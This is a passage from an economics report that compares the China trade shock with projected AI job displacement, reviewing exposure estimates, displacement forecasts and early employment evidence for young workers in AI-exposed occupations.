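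AEI adds that factories might have lost business anyway, to Vietnam and other low-wage countries or to machines. It calculates that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break. But these long averages don't show how suddenly the number of jobs fell after 2000. Acemoglu and colleagues count 17.0 million manufacturing jobs in 1991, 17.1 million in 2000 and 13.9 million in 2007.

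On automation, Autor and colleagues note that the places most exposed to it were mostly not the ones most exposed to Chinese competition. Technological change also did not clearly speed up after 2001. To the broader claim that the jobs would have gone anyway, they reply that the losses were unusually concentrated in place and time. The losses came within a short period because China was large and rose rapidly, and they fell mainly on smaller cities and towns, where the resulting local recessions made losing a job more damaging. This helps explain why the losses did so much harm, but it does not show how many of the jobs would have survived without Chinese competition.

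Their strongest response is that few displaced workers got the new jobs. Heckman and Fang agree that displaced workers mostly stayed where they were. Any jobs that moved to other regions therefore went mostly to other people. Even in exposed zones that eventually gained jobs, records that follow individual workers show that former factory workers filled few of them. MIT News' *Q&A* with Autor describes the same split, with slightly cheaper goods for consumers nationally and devastated livelihoods for workers in many places.

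The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. Autor and colleagues also think the country gained overall from trade with China, and they do not see their findings as a case for new trade barriers. Heckman and Fang are right that local job losses do not establish a national loss. But even if gains elsewhere offset the local losses, the people who lost their jobs may not have recovered, and cheaper goods would have made up for only a small part of a lost factory wage.

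### Scoring the national forecasts

Forecasters who expected small effects on national income did well. The official study of China's WTO entry forecast that tariff cuts would change GDP and wages by less than 0.05 percent, and later models of China's much larger productivity growth mostly give a gain of about 0.2 percent. Yet imports from China grew about thirty times as much as the official study predicted. The national forecast was close despite this error because gains to consumers and other companies offset most of the losses to workers and firms that competed with China. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model was good.

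The effect on the total number of jobs is still unsettled. Scott's forecast of 817,000 lost jobs by 2010 is less than half of Acemoglu and colleagues' larger totals. If Wang and colleagues or Bloom and co-authors are closer to the truth, Scott may have been wrong even about the direction of the effect. These disagreements also leave open whether the full-employment assumption failed for the country as a whole.

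Even where the national forecast was accurate, it was of little use to exposed towns. An official in North Hickory who relied on it would have expected income to change by less than 0.05 percent, about a hundredth of the local loss that Autor and colleagues later estimated.

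## How AI displacement estimates are made

Published figures for the share of American workers whom AI could seriously affect range from less than 1 percent to almost half. Much of that spread comes from what researchers count and where they set the cutoff, not from different views of the technology. Many of the figures measure AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Estimating displacement from exposure requires further assumptions about adoption, sales and hiring. Trade economists made several of the same assumptions in the 1990s.

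### 47 percent or 9 percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) describes how Frey and Osborne labeled the automation potential of a sample of occupations and used a machine-learning program to score the rest. Melanie Arntz and two co-authors later modeled automation task by task, using a survey of what individual workers did, and estimated 9 percent.

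Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers. Of these, 100 only enter invoices, which software can do, and the other 900 also chase late payments and advise the owner. A researcher who scores the whole occupation as automatable will count all 1,000 jobs as at risk, while one who scores each worker's own tasks will count only 100. But the lower figure isn't necessarily the better forecast, because an employer with ten bookkeepers could automate the invoices and give the remaining work to six of them.

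Far fewer than 47 percent of American jobs have disappeared since 2013, although the two decades are not yet over. Frey and Osborne's high-risk group included most office clerks and factory workers, and such jobs have declined unevenly. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions, fell in the 2020 recession and did not return to its earlier level, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

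The list of vulnerable jobs has also changed. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, estimates that AI could automate 75.5 percent of the work in office and administrative support. The figure is only 14.4 percent for production jobs and 20 percent for transportation jobs, which Frey and Osborne had also considered vulnerable in 2013. Their list would therefore be a poor guide for a factory town preparing for today's AI.

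### Rating tasks one at a time

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer OpenAI, produced the task ratings behind many current estimates. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database.
2. Human raters and an early version of the GPT-4 model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality. A task could have direct exposure, exposure only with extra software built on the model, or none.
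3. They added up the tasks in each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In the main measure, tasks that need extra software count half:

   *exposure = share directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with extra software*

4. They matched the occupations to employment figures.

A hypothetical payroll clerk has four core tasks, each with a weight of two, and two supplemental tasks, each with a weight of one. One core task, or 20 percent of the total weight, is directly exposed. Two core tasks and one supplemental task, or 50 percent, are exposed only with extra software. The main measure counts these software-dependent tasks at half weight, so the clerk's exposure is 45 percent. It is 20 percent if they are excluded and 70 percent if they count in full. A researcher who defines high exposure as at least half of all tasks would classify the clerk as highly exposed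 only on the last measure.

On the main measure, 80 percent of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. With the human ratings, the share in occupations with at least half exposed was 3 percent assuming no extra software and 49 percent assuming all of it. The result therefore varied by a factor of 16 depending on the assumption about software that companies had not yet built.

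The ratings are also rough. The human raters knew language models well but usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time on the main measure. Barbers scored as fairly exposed because the method did not account for how important each task was to the job.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt AI, and they did not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. Their rubric described the models of early 2023. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, uses the Eloundou scores because they cover what AI could automate and not just what it already has. The scores account for new software but not for better models, so a forecaster who uses them in 2026 is probably understating what AI can do.

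People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could theoretically handle. Caixin's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026) cites research by the AI developer Anthropic on computing and mathematical work, where the theoretical share was 94 percent of tasks and the actual share was 33 percent.

### From faster work to lost jobs

EIG calculates that less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could do at least 90 percent of the tasks, and about 27 percent are in occupations where it could do at least half. It adds that there is no evidence on how many of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is in danger. Economists studying the China shock, by contrast, could estimate how many jobs were lost for a given rise in imports.

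Cheaper output can also increase sales. For a given product,

*jobs afterward ÷ jobs before = (new labor per unit ÷ old labor per unit) × (new sales ÷ old sales)*

Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a firm's work, so each unit of output takes 25 percent less labor. The same exposure can then have different effects on employment. If sales stay the same, the firm needs 25 percent fewer workers. If lower prices raise sales by a third, it needs the same number, and if they raise sales by half, it needs 12.5 percent more.

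An AI exposure score may be wrong about whether employment will rise or fall, as well as by how much. This is a larger gap than any in the trade models' treatment of exposed industries. More imports of a competing product usually reduce demand for the domestic version, while AI can make a domestic firm's own product cheaper and so increase demand for it.

### National totals

The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs around the world. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* lists this estimate among the dramatic forecasts. The estimate is also a measure of exposure. It includes jobs in which AI would make workers more productive, so it is not a forecast that 40 percent of jobs will disappear.

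Goldman Sachs publishes displacement forecasts. In an earlier version, its economists assumed that AI would replace jobs with at least 50 percent of their tasks exposed and assist in jobs with 10 to 49 percent exposed. They estimated that AI would replace 7 percent of US jobs and assist in 63 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market*. EIG's share of workers above the same nominal 50 percent cutoff is almost four times Goldman's 7 percent, because the two used different ratings and weights.

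The bank's newer estimates start from productivity instead. Briggs described the method in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*. He takes the bank's forecast that full adoption of AI will raise productivity by 15 percent, then multiplies it by the number of workers that past technologies displaced for each point of productivity growth. The latest result, from October 2026, is that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers:

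*15 percent × 0.6 = 9 percent*

Slower hiring would lower employment by another 3 percent. In August 2025 Briggs and Sarah Dong had used the same 15 percent but estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. Their estimate implies a multiplier between 0.40 and 0.47. The increase to 9 percent therefore came from a larger multiplier between productivity and displacement, not from a higher forecast of what AI can do.

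This multiplier works much like the fixed number of jobs per billion dollars in some NAFTA forecasts. It rests on better evidence, but it still assumes that AI will displace as many workers per point of productivity as earlier technologies did. The multiplier is too low if AI replaces whole jobs more often than spreadsheets or industrial machines did, and too high if AI mostly helps workers produce more.

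Nine percent is about 15 million workers. Briggs expects wide adoption to take around ten years, according to Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market*. At that pace, AI would displace about 1.5 million workers a year. Layoffs and business closures already eliminate roughly 30 million jobs a year, by EIG's count, so AI would raise that total by about 5 percent. Like Arnold's comparison for NAFTA, this percentage does not show how concentrated the losses would be.

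eWeek's *Goldman Sachs* reports that Goldman's economists expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point while displaced workers looked for jobs, and noted that such disruptions have usually faded within about two years. A rough calculation shows how much the rise in unemployment depends on how long workers take to find new jobs. If AI displaces 6.5 percent of workers evenly over ten years, 0.65 percent lose their jobs each year. With the same displacement and the same AI capability, unemployment rises by about half a point if each worker is out of work for nine months and about two points if each is out of work for three years.

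Briggs has since found that the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Lichtenberg reports that across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies tend to automate and cut staff when the economy slows, so displacement that looks manageable as a ten-year average could occur largely in one recession, when other employers are hiring least.

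For the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, more than 1,000 companies estimated how their staffing would change by 2030. The Forum scaled up their answers and projected 170 million new jobs worldwide and 92 million displaced, a net gain of 78 million. But these totals also include the effects of aging populations, the shift to clean energy and other trends. AI and information processing accounted for only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the displaced ones.

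Employers know their own plans better than an outside economist does, but they know much less about whether a competitor will use AI to take their customers. A survey of their plans therefore misses jobs that will be lost when companies close unexpectedly before 2030. Congressman Lewis Payne's survey of companies before the NAFTA vote had the same limitation.

### Acemoglu's calculation and what replaced it

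Daron Acemoglu, who also worked on the national job totals for the China shock, estimated AI's effect on output in a 2024 paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025). He reasoned that if AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets his inputs beside those that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula that year:

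| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (product of the four) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ by a factor of ten because differences in the inputs multiply, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain over ten years as 1.1 to 1.6 percent, including the effect of extra investment.

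Acemoglu's exposure figure may be too low because of how he interpreted the ratings behind it. The ratings divide tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and one group covers 50 to 90 percent. Eloundou and colleagues gave that group a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read this as exactly 50 percent of the work and left the whole group out. Arnon included it at 70 percent, gave more weight to the next group up, and found that 40 percent of labor income was exposed instead of 20 percent. This gap comes from how the two economists used the same ratings, before any forecast about AI.

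Arnon's study keeps Acemoglu's formula but adds an adoption curve based on personal computers, the internet and other technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using within a decade of their introduction. Arnon assumes that AI will at first save 25 percent of labor costs, the rough average from trials of tools such as GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, and that the savings will grow to 40 percent over several decades. Arnon expects AI to raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

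Arnon also keeps Acemoglu's assumption that only 23 percent of exposed tasks will be worth automating. That number comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a system for each use. A general language model needs much less setup for a new task, so the share could be considerably higher. Doubling it to 46 percent would double the formula's long-run gain.

Neither calculation includes an estimate of lost jobs, and many other macroeconomic studies of AI also omit one. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Tom Cunningham's comparison of growth forecasts, records that some of them don't discuss employment. Aghion and Bunel do discuss it, citing French data in which automation increased firms' and industries' demand for labor, although a firm that grows may take work from competitors that don't automate.

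The standard models are little help with the national total. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes their predictions about employment as indeterminate in the short run and neutral in the long run. The long-run prediction is close to the full-employment assumption in the NAFTA models, so it is not evidence about AI.

In July 2026 Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in a letter calling for research and safeguards before AI transforms the economy, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The letter warned that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports. His 2024 estimate did not cover that possibility, so it should not be taken as his current view of the risk.

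### A task model with unemployment

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, added unemployment to a task model. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers, and all others, whom AI does not directly affect. Displacement then works as follows:

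1. AI takes over tasks, so employers want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage.
2. The cognitive wage falls, but it closes only half of the remaining gap each year. Employers lay off the workers they do not want at that wage.
3. Laid-off workers search in both groups, but their search outside cognitive work is much less effective.
4. Other employers post new openings gradually, so unemployment rises until hiring catches up.

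The table gives the main inputs and results for three scenarios in 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's labor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
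| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first three rows and subtracting the new tasks gives the share of work that people lose to AI. This share is 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one. As in Acemoglu's formula, moderate differences in each input produce a much larger difference in the result.

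The scenarios begin from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and did about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The extreme scenario requires that last share to reach 30 percent by 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. That would be much faster than the adoption curve Arnon uses, but his curve is based on technologies that often required new equipment or wiring.

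Some evidence supports the re-employment figures. In normal times, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one outside cognitive work. Among managers and professionals, the share is only 10 percent, which would imply a search effectiveness of about 9 percent. Korinek and colleagues therefore chose lower values for the two more disruptive scenarios. They also reasoned that moving is harder when many people search at once for jobs that employers have not yet created. This approach is a considerable improvement on models in which workers changed industries freely.

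Demand for cheaper output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which plays a role similar to the Armington elasticity. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If AI makes a task 10 percent cheaper relative to others, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it, so spending on that task falls. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. If it were above one, spending on the cheaper task would rise, which could save some jobs for people who do the task with AI's help. The choice of 0.5 is reasonable, but Korinek and colleagues took it from other studies, as trade modelers did with their elasticities.

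Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) criticized Acemoglu's estimate early on for leaving out gains from better science. Acemoglu had excluded them because they might not arrive within ten years. In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. But they regard this as a probable lower bound, because in their model better research does not lead to better AI.

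### Warnings from developers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He did not publish a calculation. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the warning about entry-level jobs.

The two halves of the 2025 warning are hard to reconcile without further assumptions. If a fifth of cognitive jobs were entry-level, those entry-level jobs would make up about 12 percent of all employment, and half of them about 6 percent. If AI eliminated that half and none of the workers found another job, unemployment would rise from about 4 percent to about 10 percent. Reaching 20 percent would take heavy losses well beyond entry-level work. The warning therefore requires either very slow re-employment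 or a much wider shock than its best-known sentence describes.

The Anthropic Institute's later scenarios show what would have to happen for Amodei's forecast to come true. Only the extreme scenario, with unemployment at 11.9 percent in 2030, falls within his range. The scenarios do not revise his forecast, since Korinek and colleagues do not speak for Anthropic. Fortune reports that the company has not said which scenario it considers more likely, and its *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own expectations about AI.

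Developers see unreleased models before anyone else, so their views on future capability deserve weight. But that knowledge does little to help predict how long a laid-off junior accountant will look for work. Developers also sell AI, and a reputation for building powerful models can attract customers and investors.

### The trade tests applied to AI estimates

The table groups the current estimates by the tests used for the trade forecasts. Adoption falls under the size of the shock, re-employment under duration, and demand for cheaper output under the national total.

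| Estimate | Size of the shock | Pattern across jobs | Place | Duration | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Models of early 2023 and software built on them; no adoption date | Score for each occupation | None | None | None; demand left out |
| International Monetary Fund | Exposed jobs; no adoption path | By occupation | Countries, not towns | None | None; demand left out |
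| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Productivity up 15% at full adoption, in about ten years | None in the headline figure | None | Earlier disruptions faded in about two years; losses come faster in recessions | Up to 9% displaced; demand only as reflected in past averages |
| World Economic Forum | Employers' plans to 2030 | By type of job | Countries, not towns | Does not follow workers | AI adds 2 million jobs worldwide; demand as employers expect it |
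| Arnon | 40% of GDP exposed, 23% of exposed tasks automated; savings grow; adoption follows earlier technologies | Exposure by occupation | None | Output to 2075; no job search | Output only; exposed sectors grow faster |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI does 4, 12 or 30% of tasks by 2030 | Two groups of workers | None | Month by month to 2030, with slow job search | Unemployment of 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9%; weak demand response |
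| Amodei, 2025 | Future models, adopted quickly | Entry-level office jobs | None | Losses within one to five years; slow re-employment implied | Unemployment of 10 to 20%; demand not stated |

As the column for place shows, none of these estimates predicts employment or wages for a town or commuting zone. This is the most obvious gap they share with the trade forecasts, since the official study of China's WTO entry treated the United States as a single region. Combining occupation scores with local employment data shows where exposed workers live, but it doesn't predict the losses there.

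Forecasters still mostly assume the size of the shock rather than estimate it. The U.S. International Trade Commission held China's development fixed when it estimated the effects of lower tariffs, and exposure scores are similarly based on AI models as of one date. Goldman's productivity forecast stayed at 15 percent between August 2025 and October 2026 while the models improved considerably. Arnon allows for better technology, as do Korinek and colleagues, but they choose the rate of improvement themselves. If that rate is wrong, the forecast will be off even if they model the labor market carefully.

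Goldman's estimate of a two-year recovery relies on averages from earlier disruptions. Trade economists relied on similar averages when they drew confidence from Blanchard and Katz's study of state recoveries, but those averages proved a poor guide to the China shock.

Other assumptions have improved. Goldman's estimates and those of Korinek and colleagues let unemployment rise, which static trade models that assumed full employment could not do. Several estimates include a path for adoption, so researchers will be able to check them before the transition is over. Korinek and colleagues also publish results for very different sets of inputs, but they leave out recessions, when Briggs found that most of the damage occurs.

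Their model keeps a weaker form of one assumption from trade models. Every worker in it is either employed or looking for work, so nobody can stop looking, as many people did in places exposed to Chinese imports. A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, with no penalty for lost experience. If AI affects office workers as Chinese competition affected low-paid factory workers, the model could show unemployment returning to normal even though many of those workers were still out of the labor force or in worse jobs.

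## How an AI shock would differ from a trade shock

Competition from China did lasting harm partly because it fell on less-educated workers in places with few other good employers. AI is likely to affect different people in different places, and some economists conclude that an AI shock would be easier to absorb. Others think it could be worse, because AI can spread faster and reach more occupations at once. Employment data through mid-2026 don't settle the question, but they suggest where any damage would appear first.

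### Who is exposed, and where

In June 2026 EIG, an economic research group, compared the workers most exposed to AI with those most exposed to Chinese imports. For the trade shock, its economists chose industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 percentage points relative to the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. These industries, all in manufacturing, employed about 6 million people. Another 14 percent of American workers had some exposure, and 82 percent had none.

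For AI, EIG used the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and tried several cutoffs. The table shows its broadest group, workers in occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks.

| | Most exposed to China | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High-school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
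| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

Americans have become better educated since the 1990s, but that explains at most part of the education gap between workers exposed to Chinese imports and workers exposed to AI. Workers exposed to Chinese imports had less education than other workers at the time, while workers exposed to AI have more than other workers today. With a stricter cutoff for AI exposure, the exposed group is even better educated and better paid.

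The last row matters because a place can absorb a small loss of jobs much more easily than a large one. EIG points out that a few million job losses spread evenly across the country would have been a small addition to normal turnover. When the same losses are concentrated in factory towns, they overwhelm the remaining employers, who also lose customers as laid-off workers spend less. If AI exposure is nearly the same everywhere, fewer places should fall into this kind of slump.

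However, these ratios measure how unevenly a shock falls, not its size. Suppose job losses are proportional to exposure. If Chinese competition eliminated 1 percent of jobs in an average commuting zone, the ten zones most exposed to it would have lost 5.8 percent. If AI eliminated 5 percent of jobs in an average zone, the ten zones most exposed to AI would lose 6 percent.

EIG's numbers don't assume a loss of that size, but they are consistent with one. Its broadest AI group is 5.7 times as large as its China group. If workers in both groups were equally likely to lose their jobs, the zones most exposed to AI would do slightly worse than those most exposed to China (5.7 × 1.2 ≈ 6.8, against 5.8), and the rest of the country would do far worse than it did in the China shock. EIG thinks losses that large are unlikely. But an even spread is reassuring only if the total loss is small, and we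 can't tell from the exposure scores whether it will be.

The averages may also hide some vulnerable towns. Customer service representatives are among the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic. A town with 50,000 jobs could lose 8 percent of them if a call center employing 4,000 people closed. Its average exposure might still look ordinary, because most towns have plenty of office work. The broad industry categories in the NAFTA forecasts hid the potteries in the same way.

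### Why educated workers might adapt better

EIG bases its optimism about workers exposed to AI on how similarly well-paid and educated workers fared in earlier shocks. Over 16 years, the lowest-paid third of manufacturing workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers in other industries. The best-paid third lost almost nothing. The economist Danny Yagan found that people with the highest earnings before the 2007–2009 recession were the least likely to be out of work in 2015. Studies of coal mining's decline also link education to better recovery.

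The same seems to be true of places. In *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), an episode of EIG's podcast The New Bazaar, EIG chief economist Adam Ozimek named Raleigh and San Jose as two cities that faced intense Chinese competition and did fine. He thinks skilled residents helped by starting businesses and finding new uses for local workers and buildings.

Ozimek says he and most other economists expected trade with China to widen wage inequality but not to leave so many people out of work. He argues that economists have drawn the wrong lesson from this mistake and now expect every shock to be equally hard to absorb. Trade with China did the most damage to particular kinds of people and places, and AI seems likely to affect others most.

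This is a good objection to a simple analogy between the two shocks, but the evidence comes from shocks that left other skilled jobs open. When a furniture factory closed, its accountant could keep the books for a hospital, because Chinese imports did not compete with hospitals or with accountants. The accountant's skills transferred easily because the two jobs are similar, and for the same reason, software that can do the factory's accounts can probably do the hospital's too.

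San Jose has the same problem. An engineer there could move from making computers to writing software, but computer programmers now rank highest in Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI, and observed uses of its Claude models cover 75 percent of their work. The recession is a better test of a broad shock because hiring fell in most industries at once. But employers eventually wanted the same kinds of skilled workers again, which they might not after an AI shock.

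Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs at a faster rate. EIG expects educated workers to have an advantage in finding new jobs. Educated workers in exposed occupations may still find work sooner than less-educated people do, and something other than AI may be slowing their search, but the finding is a reason not to assume that their advantage will hold.

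Adapting may also require people to learn more advanced work, and AI could make that harder for beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, received an AI drafting tool. After 90 days, the tool had raised the quality of their drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. When the researchers tested the lawyers' judgment without the tool, only those with at least seven years of experience had improved on average.

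Google ran and paid for the experiment, and David Autor wrote the paper with six Google employees. The experiment tested one task in one profession, so it can't establish how people learn in others. But if the result is typical, junior workers could produce better work with AI without gaining the expertise that would help them move to another job.

### When the next job is exposed too

Displaced factory workers could in principle look for work in the large part of the economy that did not compete with imports. In EIG's broadest group, more than a quarter of workers are in jobs that AI could substantially take over, including many that displaced office workers would apply for. If AI halves the number of office openings and doubles the number of applicants, there will be a quarter as many openings per applicant.

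Office workers could instead move into nursing, construction or other work that AI affects less. But most stay in office work even in normal times, and retraining is slow. If many people move, they may hold down pay for workers already in those jobs, much as laid-off textile workers did for waitresses after NAFTA.

The list of safe jobs may also shrink. EIG's 27 percent leaves out jobs that have become exposed since early 2023. Import competition also spread to new products, but it rarely threatened the service jobs that displaced factory workers might take. A worker who retrains could lose the new job to AI five years later, much as a sewing-machine operator who moved from a clothing factory to a toy factory could lose the second job to imports.

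EIG replies that governments would have more effective tools against a broad shock. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates for the whole country, but could not cut them only for North Carolina's furniture towns. Large job losses from AI would also come with rapid economic growth, which should raise demand for other kinds of workers.

This is an important difference from the China shock, but the benefit depends on whether employers hire people to meet the extra demand. If lower interest rates lead families to build more houses, construction companies will need more workers. But accounting firms may need more computing power and few additional accountants if businesses buy more accounting services that software mostly provides. Interest-rate cuts would then help displaced office workers mainly if they could move into occupations where people still do most of the work.

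*Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger 2026) argues that people who forecast both very rapid growth and mass unemployment usually fail to explain where the additional output would go. Someone has to buy what AI produces, and those buyers will also want other things. This is a reason to think permanent mass unemployment is less likely. It helps less in judging the transition, because the new spending may create jobs that displaced workers can't do.

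### Speed

Chinese exporters needed factories, ports and workers before they could take customers from American manufacturers. Franz (2026) argues in *Is AI the new China Shock?* that AI may spread faster because it does not require hundreds of millions of people to move. EIG similarly argues that an employer could replace someone who works on a laptop almost as easily as it installs a program.

Many workers already have access to AI tools. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which adoption among American workers approached 50 percent. But access doesn't mean an employer has reorganized work around AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers encouraged AI use, provided their own chatbots and trained workers to use them, 93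 percent had tried a chatbot at work, but only 28 percent used one daily and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day.

EIG expects computing hardware to slow the spread further. Companies need data centers to run enough AI to replace millions of workers, and prices for information-processing equipment have been rising at their fastest pace since 1959. But companies are building quickly. Franz reports that five American technology companies were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026, up 83 percent in a year. The hardware shortage probably rules out an overnight replacement of office workers, but it is a weaker reason to expect the decade-long transition in some forecasts.

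The pace matters even if the total number of displaced workers stays the same. Suppose AI displaces 9 percent of American workers, the top of Goldman Sachs' latest estimate, and each is out of work for nine months:

| Time over which AI displaces them | Workers displaced each year | Added unemployment during the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.5 million | 0.7 percentage points |
| Three years | 5 million | 2.3 percentage points |

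The second row probably understates the problem. With more than three times as many people searching at once, many would take longer than nine months to find work. A faster transition also gives employers less time to reduce staff through retirements instead of layoffs.

AI could spread slowly through the economy and still transform particular jobs quickly. Berger expects a series of changes that reach different occupations at different times over years or decades, some of them rapid. He also expects more disruption from changes within jobs than from people changing jobs. If he is right, average adoption figures would be a poor guide for people in the occupations that change fastest, much as national averages were for people in furniture towns.

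### What Autor, Slok and other economists said in 2026

In a May post, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "the AI shock is following the same playbook" as the China shock, which he considers good news (Apollo, 2026). In his account, some workers lost their jobs to Chinese competition, but growth in services, exports and new businesses kept national unemployment low. He expects AI to create more than enough opportunities to replace the jobs it eliminates.

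Slok also cites radiology. AI has automated parts of medical imaging, yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent over the past decade, according to Rogelberg. Automating some tasks therefore need not reduce employment in an occupation, especially when demand for the service is growing. The example is less informative about occupations in which AI can do nearly all the tasks.

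Slok's account of the China shock is too optimistic because it omits the people in exposed places who stopped looking for work and the continuing dispute about the shock's effect on total national employment. In February he had been more cautious about AI's benefits, writing that AI had yet to show up clearly in national economic data and might never do so (reported in Ma 2026).

Autor, whose research did the most to document the damage from Chinese imports, said that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock", according to Rogelberg. Chinese competition was purely harmful to American manufacturers because it forced down the prices they could charge, but AI will make many firms more productive. Autor still expects AI to displace workers, but by taking over particular functions across many industries and regions.

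His distinction applies best to a firm that adopts AI successfully. That firm may suddenly undercut its slower competitors on price, much as imports from China undercut furniture makers. The competitors' workers could lose their jobs even though their own employer never automated anything.

In October Autor told Lichtenberg that he did not expect AI to cause a large net loss of jobs. He was more worried that it would eliminate some specialties while creating others, and that the people who lost the old careers would generally not get the new ones. Slok and Autor therefore differ less about the national job total than about what it means for displaced workers. The trade record supports Autor, since few former factory workers got the new jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports.

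AI developers also disagree with one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July that AI had not materially raised American unemployment, while Amodei had repeatedly warned of heavy white-collar job losses. Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the data so far and Amodei was predicting what more capable models would do.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

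The most discussed evidence that AI affects jobs comes from payroll records held by the company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that together had 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment growth by age.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This gives the study's headline figure:

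*0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent below where it would be with equal growth*

The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations.

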